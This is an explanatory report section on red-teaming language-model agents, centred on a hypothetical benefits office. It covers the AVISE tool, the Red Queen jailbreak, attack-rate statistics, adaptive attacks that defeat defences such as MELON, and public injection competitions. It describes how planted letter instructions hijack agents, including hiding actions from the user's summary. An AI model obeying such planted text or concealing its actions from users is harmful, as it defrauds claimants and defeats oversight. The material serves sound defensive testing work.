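Their review is more useful as a guide to methods than as a measure of the field. It draws on 4,340 records from five databases, covering 2022 to 2025. But the search terms they list for one database are joined by "or" and include "automated" and "hate speech detection", so a paper unrelated to red teaming could qualify. They also did not search the main preprint server, although many of the studies they discuss are preprints.

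Public competitions bring in people whom no office would think of hiring. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, according to Majumdar and colleagues. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw reported. Bounty hunters concentrate on what pays and seldom report failed attempts, so the office learns that an attack is possible but not how often it works. Competition organisers can record every attempt. Either way, the office would have to give the public a copy of the system with invented claimants, so the live settings and the staff would remain untested.

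### AVISE: one model attacks, another grades

When one model attacks another and a third judges the answers, testers have to choose the attacker and the judge carefully. Srivastava and colleagues observe that older models often make better attackers because they are less likely to refuse to write harmful prompts, whereas the judge should be as capable as possible.

One example is AVISE, open-source software from Lempinen and colleagues. In each test, it loads the settings, runs the attacks, grades the answers and writes a report. A component called a connector sends prompts to the target and collects its replies. Users can replace the connector, the attacks or the grader without rebuilding the rest.

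The researchers demonstrated it with a jailbreak called Red Queen, in which the user disguises a harmful aim as a wish to prevent harm. For example, someone posing as a teacher asks for help stopping students from making a fake passport, and over several messages leads the model towards explaining how to make one. The researchers chose 25 such conversations from a published collection of 560. These conversations covered six illegal activities, including insurance fraud and drug smuggling, and the user posed as a teacher, police officer, lawyer, friend or relative.

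The researchers ran the 25 conversations against nine open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights. In one round, the software sent the prepared messages unchanged. In the other, a small language model rewrote every message after the first to fit the target's last reply. Its prompt described the task as a game in which it had to get an opponent to reveal fictional instructions. A second copy of the small model graded the results, and the researchers then read every conversation.

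The researchers read the results themselves and counted 19 successes among the 225 unchanged attacks (8%) and 108 among the 225 rewritten ones (48%). Many of the unchanged attacks failed because the conversation drifted and the next prepared message no longer made sense. A human attacker would have changed the message, so the 48% figure is more realistic.

The automatic grader was right 92% of the time on the rewritten attacks but only 79% on the unchanged ones. Of the 60 successes it reported on the unchanged attacks, 44 were false alarms. For one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, these errors reversed the result. By the grader's count, rewriting the messages reduced successful attacks from 13 to 10, but by the researchers' own reading, it increased them from 2 to 6. An office that trusted the grader would have concluded that this model resisted adaptive attacks better than fixed ones.

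The experiment also used only 25 attacks per model in each round, which is enough to separate the weakest models from the strongest but not to rank those in between. AVISE displays a warning when a test has fewer than 100 runs. The targets were bare models, with no documents to read, no tools and no filters. The results therefore show that these models were vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak, but not that a system built on them would be.

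To use AVISE on its assistant, the benefits office would need a connector that puts letters into the copy's scanning queue and a grader that compares the case files before and after the test. The grader would be easier to build than one that judges whether answers are harmful, since ordinary software can check whether a bank account has changed.

### Grading the outcomes

A language model is still useful for grading summaries, where the harm may come from a missing sentence, but testers need to check its grades. Srivastava and colleagues report that, in one experiment, changing the style of answers increased a judging model's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. In the worst cases, deliberate manipulation made the judge miss every harmful answer. The researchers advise using several judges and disclosing their instructions.

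For an agent, a pass or fail result also leaves out too much, so testers should count four outcomes separately. The assistant might ignore the planted instruction, warn the caseworker about it, try to open the other claimant's file but be blocked by the case-management software, or change the bank account. In the third case the model failed and the software blocked it, so the office is safe only as long as nobody loosens that permission.

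The testers should also check for delayed effects. Srivastava and colleagues describe attacks that leave instructions in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. If the assistant keeps notes between letters, the testers need to send it some ordinary letters after the malicious one and then check all the files again.

### The report and the repairs

A finding is useful only if someone else can reproduce it. The report should therefore include the exact letter, the versions of the model and its instructions, the permissions at the time, how many times the attack was tried and how often it worked, and which safeguards failed. It should also list the attacks that failed and the threat models nobody tested. Otherwise, a manager may read a short list of flaws as proof that there are no others.

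Majumdar and colleagues expect an organisation to track every flaw, rank the flaws by risk, repair those that matter and check that the repairs have not caused new problems. They do not expect every flaw to be fixed, but they argue that red teaming without these steps is merely "performative".

Suppose an instruction planted in a letter led the assistant to change another claimant's bank account in six of 100 attempts. The office could add the letter's wording to a filter, which takes an afternoon and stops that letter. It could tell the assistant more firmly to ignore instructions in letters, which may reduce the six to two. Or it could limit the assistant's account to the sender's own file, which stops this route however well the next letter is written. The office should choose this last repair, even though it takes longest because somebody has to change the case-management software.

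Automatically written reports can lead an office to choose weaker fixes. AVISE uses a language model to summarise each test and recommend fixes. In the example that Lempinen and colleagues published, the model recommends keyword-based filtering and a blacklist of prohibited actions, among other things. According to Srivastava and colleagues, attackers easily get around keyword filters by rephrasing or encoding a request.

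### The retest, and when to repeat it

A retest has three parts. The testers send the original letter again many times, since a single failed attack could be luck. Somebody who knows about the repair then tries to write a letter that gets around it. Finally, the office runs a batch of genuine letters through the assistant to check that it still handles them properly. An assistant that refused every letter mentioning a bank account would do very well against the fraud ring, but claimants who had changed banks would not get paid.

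The office should test again whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the assistant's instructions, permissions, tools or guidance documents. A new tool deserves the most attention. For instance, once the assistant can send email, a planted instruction that used to spoil one summary could make it send a case file to a stranger.

Repeating the whole test after every change would cost too much, so the office can keep the attacks that once worked as a fixed set and rerun only those. It can then run a full test once a year or before the assistant gets a new tool. Microsoft has built software called RAMPART that converts red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief US. The weakness of fixed sets matters less here because they are used to detect old flaws that have come back, but they still can't show that the system is free of new ones.

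Between tests, the office has to watch the live service. It can search the log of changes for unusual patterns, such as several claimants moving their payments to the same account. It can also keep a few files for invented claimants. No genuine letter would mention these claimants, so any change to their files is a reason to investigate. Majumdar and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones, which favors a few precise alerts of this kind.

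Monitoring detects an attack only after it has happened. But it is the only one of the six methods that shows what real attackers are doing, and staff can add each letter they catch to the fixed set.

### The criticism that testers look only at the model

Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming leaves out much of this. They argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions, but that in AI it has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. They propose that it cover seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and people who know the work, as well as technical staff.

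The benefits office shows why the early stages matter. At inception, a red team could have asked whether the assistant needed to be able to change bank accounts. Testers can ask the same question once the assistant is in use, but by then the office may have cut the staff who used to make those changes.

A system's retirement is easy to overlook. When the office replaces its assistant, the old assistant's account may still have access to the case files, and years of scanned letters may remain in backups that nobody monitors.

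The paper argues for broader red teams but reports no experiment showing that they find more flaws. Its proposal also covers effects on the workforce and society, which a team with three weeks could hardly examine. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be hard to coordinate, that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, and that tools for tracing flaws across components still have to be developed. Their narrower point, that testers should attack the whole system and not just the model, is much easier to defend. EchoLeak illustrates why, since it got data out through gaps in ordinary web security.

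Since then, practice has changed less than the advice. Srivastava and colleagues tell testers to cover the entire deployed system, including the documents it retrieves, its plug-ins and the infrastructure. Yet the five red-teaming benchmarks they describe in detail all test a model's answers. The published AVISE experiment also tested a model's answers, although AVISE's connectors could be adapted to reach a whole system.

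Microsoft now gives governments similar advice. *Microsoft recommends data controls for government AI adoption* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company's annual security report, published on 1 October 2026, recommends "system-level testing", data controls and shared security operations to support government adoption of AI. Microsoft's reasoning in its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) is close to that of Majumdar and colleagues. It argues that the most significant risks increasingly come from the relationships between technologies, users and vulnerabilities, and notes that AI systems rely on data, identities, cloud infrastructure and outside services. For the benefits office, this would mean testing the scanner, the assistant, its account and the case-management software together.

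Microsoft sells many of those components, as well as products to protect them, so it benefits from a broad view of what needs securing. Its advice is still sound, but no government has to follow it.

Microsoft has also brought in more outside testers. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The alliance could help with the shortage of testers who know other languages and legal systems, but university testers who can access only the model will still miss flaws in the rest of the deployed system.

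The people around the system are still the most neglected part of testing, even though testing them is fairly cheap. The office could put 20 summaries into the copy, five of which leave out a change of bank account, and ask caseworkers to process them as usual. If the caseworkers miss most of the five omissions, the office can't count their reading of the summary as a safeguard and should have its software show every change next to the summary.

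## How is resistance measured, and what does a score show?

Testers usually sum up a resistance test in one number, the attack success rate. If 2 of 100 malicious letters got the benefits office's assistant to change a bank account, the rate is 2%. The assistant may still be unsafe. A 2% rate could mean that the fraud ring will probably succeed at least once if it sends a hundred letters, or that two particular letters work every time. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a useful report must also include the test conditions.

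### What to state beside the rate

For the benefits office, a report that gives the rate should also contain something like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Replace the bank account in another claimant's file |
| Access and knowledge | Can mail letters; knows the public forms but not the assistant's instructions |
| Budget | Two testers for three weeks |
| Attempts | Ten letter designs, each sent ten times |
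| What counts as one trial | Each letter sent |
| How success was judged | Software compares the account number before and after |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. If both successes came from the same design, then 2% of the letters and 10% of the designs succeeded, and the attacker reached 100% of the goals because the test had only one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published "attack" success rates count goals. A researcher tries each forbidden request in many ways and records a success if any of them works.

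Testers also need to separate resistance from technical failures. If the copy of the assistant crashes before it reads a letter, the bank account stays the same, but the assistant hasn't resisted anything. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, reports the rate of technical failures separately and removes a result from the main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

### One attempt and many

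Suppose each letter has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 100 letters all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the ring has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 2%, the ring has a better than even chance after 35 letters.

Suppose that 2 of 100 letter designs always work and the other 98 never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but resending a bad design is useless, and anyone who finds one of the two good designs succeeds every time. Testers can tell these situations apart only if they send each design repeatedly and report results for each one separately.

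Most systems seem to lie somewhere in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some attacks must have had a chance close to zero.

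Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to predict what happens with many more attempts. They give each goal its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals reached within N attempts is then approximately:

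1 − C × N^(−a)

Testers estimate C and a from a smaller number of attempts. If a is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unreached goals to about 40% of what it was. The share would shrink much faster if every attempt had an equal, independent chance of success.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods and two models. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It assumes that each request's observed rate is its true rate, so it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail.

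They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Against one model, a method that randomly altered letters and capitals was less successful than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. The predictions apply only to similar requests, the same attack and model, and the same way of judging success.

Repeated attempts also have to differ in some way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 attempts sent the same text to a model with its randomness turned almost entirely off, so they amounted to little more than one attempt. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

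### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the testers send 300 letters and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. When no trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close estimate of this upper limit.

A 1% success rate matters when attackers can try often. At that rate, a ring that sends 300 letters has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if no letter succeeds in a test of 300, a ring that sends another 300 could still have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

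Larger tests lower the upper limit on the success rate slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that no successes in 520 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.57%, and none in 2,100 with a rate of up to 0.14%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

Even these limits hold only for the kinds of attack the testers tried. The calculation treats the letters as random draws from a larger collection, but nobody can draw at random from every letter a fraudster might write. For example, three hundred clean trials with planted instructions in English do not show whether the system would resist instructions in Polish.

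The trials must also be independent, but letters based on the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of letters per template and r is the correlation between their results. If the 300 letters came from 12 templates with 25 letters each, and r is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 letters then count as about 88 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large, because this correction is only approximate.

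Attacks can be related even when different people write them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a competition in which some families of attacks worked across many models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

Adaptive attacks need to be counted differently. If an expert sends 100 letters and revises each one after seeing how the last one failed, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would require another expert to start again without knowing the first one's results.

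A failed campaign is stronger evidence that a system is resistant when the team breaks weak systems much more often than strong ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. It fails against 10% of the weak and 90% of the strong, so a failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the team breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants testers to measure their methods against a system they know to be vulnerable. The benefits office could do this by giving the testers a second copy of its assistant with a safeguard removed. A failed campaign can still mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently than in real use.

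Kaur disagrees that benchmarks are close to worthless, because a few hundred trials are enough to detect failures that happen about once in a hundred attempts, and some failures are that common. By this reasoning, even one success in 520 trials is mildly reassuring, since a true rate of 1% would produce about five. The statistics are correct, but they would not reassure the office much if the one successful letter worked again when testers re-sent it. As Kaur notes, a reproducible failure shows that the system can fail in that way, which is a separate question from how often it does.

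Rates above zero also need a margin of error. *The Great Pretender* (2026), on randomness in jailbreak tests, uses the Wilson interval, a formula that remains reliable when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 6 successes in 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%, and for 2 in 100, from about 0.6% to 7%. So if the office gives its assistant a firmer instruction and the successes fall from six to two, the instruction may have had no effect. Even if it had none, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

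### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Tests that use fixed attacks overstate resistance because real attackers adapt and developers may have trained the model on the same attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined the size of this overstatement for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

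Some of the attacks used software that kept improving the prompts that came closest to the goal. In another test, more than 500 people competed to break the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful prompt presented the malicious task as a step the model had to finish before it could carry out the user's request. An attacker could do the same in a letter to the benefits office by claiming that the assistant must update a "linked" file before it can record the new address.

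Attackers also succeed more often when they know the defence. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise the material it has read. If the model tries to take the same action in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing planted instructions. An attack that did not use knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON and could add a sentence telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising the text.

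An adaptive attack can be fitted so closely to the test cases that it would not work elsewhere. CAISI guarded against this by developing new attacks on a random selection of tasks and measuring them on tasks it had set aside. The success rate was still 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest older attack.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take, so they gave their attackers a lot of it. Their search attack also received the filter's confidence score when it targeted defences that filter prompts. A fraud ring targeting the benefits office would not see that score and would only get a reply by post some weeks later. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often the ring would succeed, but it is good evidence that the original rates near zero reflected weak attacks more than strong defences.

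In their comparison of people and software on a selected set of cases, the human participants together broke 100% and the automated search broke 69%. This shows that software alone misses attacks that people can find. It does not show that one tester would do better than the software, because the human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people.

### When two rates can be compared

A buyer may want to choose the supplier with the lower attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make this comparison meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

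Their example of a comparison that fails the first condition is a published study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 responses to each forbidden request, using 49 settings of the model, and selected the most promising one, while the older method generated only one response. If each response has just a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to the quality of the jailbreak.

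Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending forbidden requests, without a jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. The two studies judged success with different software, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who publishes a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

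The second condition depends partly on the requests. One of the 160 "harmful" prompts in that earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would hardly make a model unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of them.

Mistakes by the grader, the person or software that decides whether an attack succeeded, can distort a comparison even when everything else is the same. Let A be the true success rate, t the share of real successes the grader recognises, and f the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be:

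t × A + f × (1 − A)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader judges about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its errors differ between the two. For the first system, it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although the two are equally resistant.

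Errors of this size are realistic. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with people on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not harmful. Three general language models mostly raised fewer false alarms but flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses.

Testers have to check a sample by hand to find t and f for each system. They can then rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate as (reported rate − f) ÷ (t − f). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of alarms that are genuine. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

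The simpler correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the successes the grader missed. If a grader reports 20 successes, of which 5 are false, and misses 10 real ones, the correction gives 15, but the true number is 25.

Averaging rates from different benchmarks is also a problem, because each defines success differently, so *PACE* reports them separately. The benefits office would do better to run its own comparison, with the same goals and the same number of attempts for each supplier's model. It should also give testers equal time to adapt their attacks to each model, or a supplier that trained its model on the best-known attacks will have an unfair advantage. Software can check whether a bank account changed, so the office can avoid most of the problems with graders.

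### Testing and proof

When a skilled team fails to break a system, another team may still succeed. A proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof for evasion attacks on models that label images.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, ask the model to label each copy and return the most common label. The noise is much larger than the forger's changes and drowns them out. They prove that no change smaller than a radius R can alter the result, where:

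R = (s ÷ 2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If s is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

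The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. In the earlier example, a forger fooled a simple payslip model by changing 1,000 inputs by 0.05 each, a change of size 1.58 or so. A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 would not cover that change, but it would cover changes of up to about 0.02 in each of the 1,000 inputs.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it works for very large ones. But testers can't calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee therefore comes with a confidence level, like the limit on a clean test result.

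Smoothing also makes a model less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, but for only 12% against changes of size 3. Smoothing guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a payslip that the model already mislabels may stay mislabelled.

No comparable guarantee covers free text, because there is no good way to measure whether a change is small. Adding the word "not" changes a few characters and reverses the meaning of a sentence. A fraudster can also replace every word of a malicious letter and keep its meaning. A guarantee that covers all changes of up to five characters therefore leaves out most of what an attacker would do.

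Existing guarantees for language models hold only up to a set number of changes to the prompt. SmoothLLM, the first defense with a guarantee against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that SmoothLLM's proof assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed, which is rarely true. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a newer guarantee with the same limit in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*.

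Safety guarantees weaken over long conversations. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from a model with a guaranteed 95% chance of staying safe in each turn. Over ten turns, the guarantee falls to 0.95^10, or about 60%. They get better figures by assuming that conversations develop in certain ways, but they estimate some of the numbers this requires from samples. Their formal guarantee covers only small edits to a message, such as a few changed characters, not attacks that gradually steer a conversation by its meaning.

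Limiting the assistant's account to the sender's file gives the benefits office a stronger guarantee, because engineers then only have to check that ordinary software enforces the limit. They do not have to predict how a language model will respond to every possible letter.

### Cost, damage and time to detection

If the office cannot get a complete guarantee, it will want to know how much effort an attack takes. If each letter has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the first success takes 50 letters on average. Testers can estimate this average from recorded results as (M + 1) ÷ (k + 1), where M is the number of attempts and k is the number of successes. For 100 attempts with 4 successes, the estimate is about 20.

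*Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this number across only the goals that the attacker reached at least once. Testers should also report how many goals the attacker never reached, because the median leaves them out. Feng and colleagues instead measure how many attempts per request an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. One attack on a small open model needed 484 attempts per request, and their method predicted 466 from the first 200.

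The office can use the number of attempts to estimate what the fraud ring would need to carry them out. Fifty letters are cheap to mail, but they may require 50 believable identities, and each one gives the office another chance to notice the fraud. The time an expert team takes to find the first successful attack is also useful, as long as the report includes the team's skill level and prior knowledge.

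Success rates also don't measure how much damage each attack does. The five tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, so the average of 57% combined very different kinds of harm. The benefits office should report the success rate for each attack goal separately. An attack that reveals a hidden address to a violent former partner may deserve attention before one that misspells a claimant's name, even if the first works once in 200 attempts and the second works half the time.

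The last measure is time to detection, the time between an attack succeeding and somebody noticing it. If the ring changes a bank account on Monday and the next payment goes out on Friday, the office can avoid any loss by finding the change by Thursday. Testers should report both the typical time and the share of attacks that nobody noticed, because an average of the detected attacks alone would omit the worst ones. An assistant that lets through 5% of attacks, all of which staff discover within a day, may cost the office less money than one that lets through 1% without anyone finding out.

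## What have tests of current systems found?

In the large public tests of 2025, attackers got past every AI model and published defence they took on. The best models of 2026 resist known attacks much better, especially instructions planted in documents and web pages, but an attack designed for a specific product can still succeed most of the time. Because nearly all of these results come from simulated agents, they are much better evidence of what could go wrong at the benefits office than of how often it would.

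### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025 CAISI published tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had upgraded three months earlier. The testers used AgentDojo, open-source software from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools in four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each trial the agent came across planted instructions while doing an ordinary task for its user. The trial counted as a hijacking if the agent carried out those instructions.

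The upgraded model resisted older attacks far better than its predecessor. But that advantage disappeared when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed new attacks for it, raising the success rate from 11% to 81%. The testers developed these attacks only in the workspace setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three, so a fraudster may not need to know much about a particular office. CAISI also added some more dangerous goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending out a user's files in bulk, and the agent often pursued them.

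These results cover one model, which is now two years old, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for current agents. But the gap between old and new attacks has persisted, and Nasr and colleagues found it in all four kinds of defence they tested in October 2025.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Extra text reminds the model of its real task or its rules | More than 95% against each |
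| Training (3 tested) | The developer trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4 tested) | A second model screens the text | 71% against one, more than 90% against the others |
| Hidden checks (2 tested) | The software runs a test the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% to 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

Attacks on one of the trained models reportedly succeeded 2% of the time when they came from a fixed set and 96% of the time when the attacker adapted. Training had taught the model to recognise little beyond the attacks it was trained on.

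The results for filters matter most to the benefits office, because a filter is the easiest defence to buy. Many of the successful prompts read like routine office business, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate letters. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against careless attackers. They tested different defences on different tasks, so their figures don't show which defence is best.

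Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is in everyday use and has an "Auto Mode" in which a safety classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. Anthropic hired a company to test it with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on the model Claude Opus 5, and no attempt succeeded. In August 2026, a security blogger then showed that an attack designed for this product could succeed (wunderwuzzi, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). When the user asked the agent to summarise a web page, it ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

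Both results can be right. If all 720 clean runs were independent, they would limit the true success rate to about 0.4%, or about 4% if each scenario counts as a single trial. Neither limit applies to attacks outside the 72 tested. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed. The blogger advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it in every mode. This seems like good advice even for someone who trusts the classifier, because isolation limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

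### Planted instructions and direct requests

Planted instructions succeeded more often than direct requests in a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 scenarios, in which participants attacked agents built on 22 models and given simulated tools. They tried to make an agent leak private data, adopt a forbidden aim, produce forbidden content or take a forbidden action. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged their attempts, and government experts settled appeals.

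More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1%. For forbidden actions the gap was wider, at 4.2% against 36.8%. (Measured against all 1.8 million attempts instead of sessions, the successes come to only about 3.4%, which is one more reason to ask what a rate counts.)

Participants chose their own targets and methods, so the most skilled may have preferred planted instructions, which would exaggerate the difference. But the difference persists in much stronger models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). So about one planted instruction in 35 worked, compared with one direct attempt in 10,000. Strangers reach the benefits office's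 assistant by letter, so the office should use the indirect figure and largely ignore the direct one.

A later Gray Swan competition, whose partners included the same British institute and several AI companies, concentrated on planted instructions. In most of its 41 scenarios, attackers had the harder task of making the agent do something harmful while keeping any sign of it out of the agent's reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that a user asks to check for urgent email. A planted instruction gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

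In one test, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded against each model at a roughly constant rate throughout, so they do not seem to have been running out of weaknesses to exploit. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

This is probably the most worrying of the 2025 results for the benefits office. Its caseworkers usually read the assistant's summary first, and in thousands of cases from the competition, reading an agent's own account of its work would not have protected the user. The agents also kept logs of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

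The attackers also had advantages that the fraud ring would lack. They could see the agent's conversation up to the point where their text entered it, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same advantages could do better than the average participant.

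### Differences between models

Attack success rates in the second competition ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of 17. An office choosing between models can therefore benefit from comparing their resistance.

Both competitions found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but the difference in resistance was much smaller. More time to reason made one model slightly more resistant and made almost no difference to another. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that this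 may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

Attacks also transfer between models. The organisers of the first competition collected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. A single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and for most models ten queries were enough in nearly all of them. After the second competition, CAISI noted that attacks developed against the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Testers with little time can therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a more resistant model.

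CAISI also found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than the leading American models. In some cases, the DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. CAISI's summary does not include rates. The second competition included models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, but an American model had the worst result. A model's country of origin may matter for other reasons, such as who could have tampered with it, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model's resistance.

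### How long safeguards hold against jailbreaks

To prevent misuse, developers usually train their models to refuse and add classifiers that screen requests and answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to get past these safeguards with a "universal jailbreak", a general method that works on many forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of such tests. According to the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The experts still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

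Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for somebody acting on impulse, but a small one for an organised group, which needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it. The time also depends on the team's skill, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

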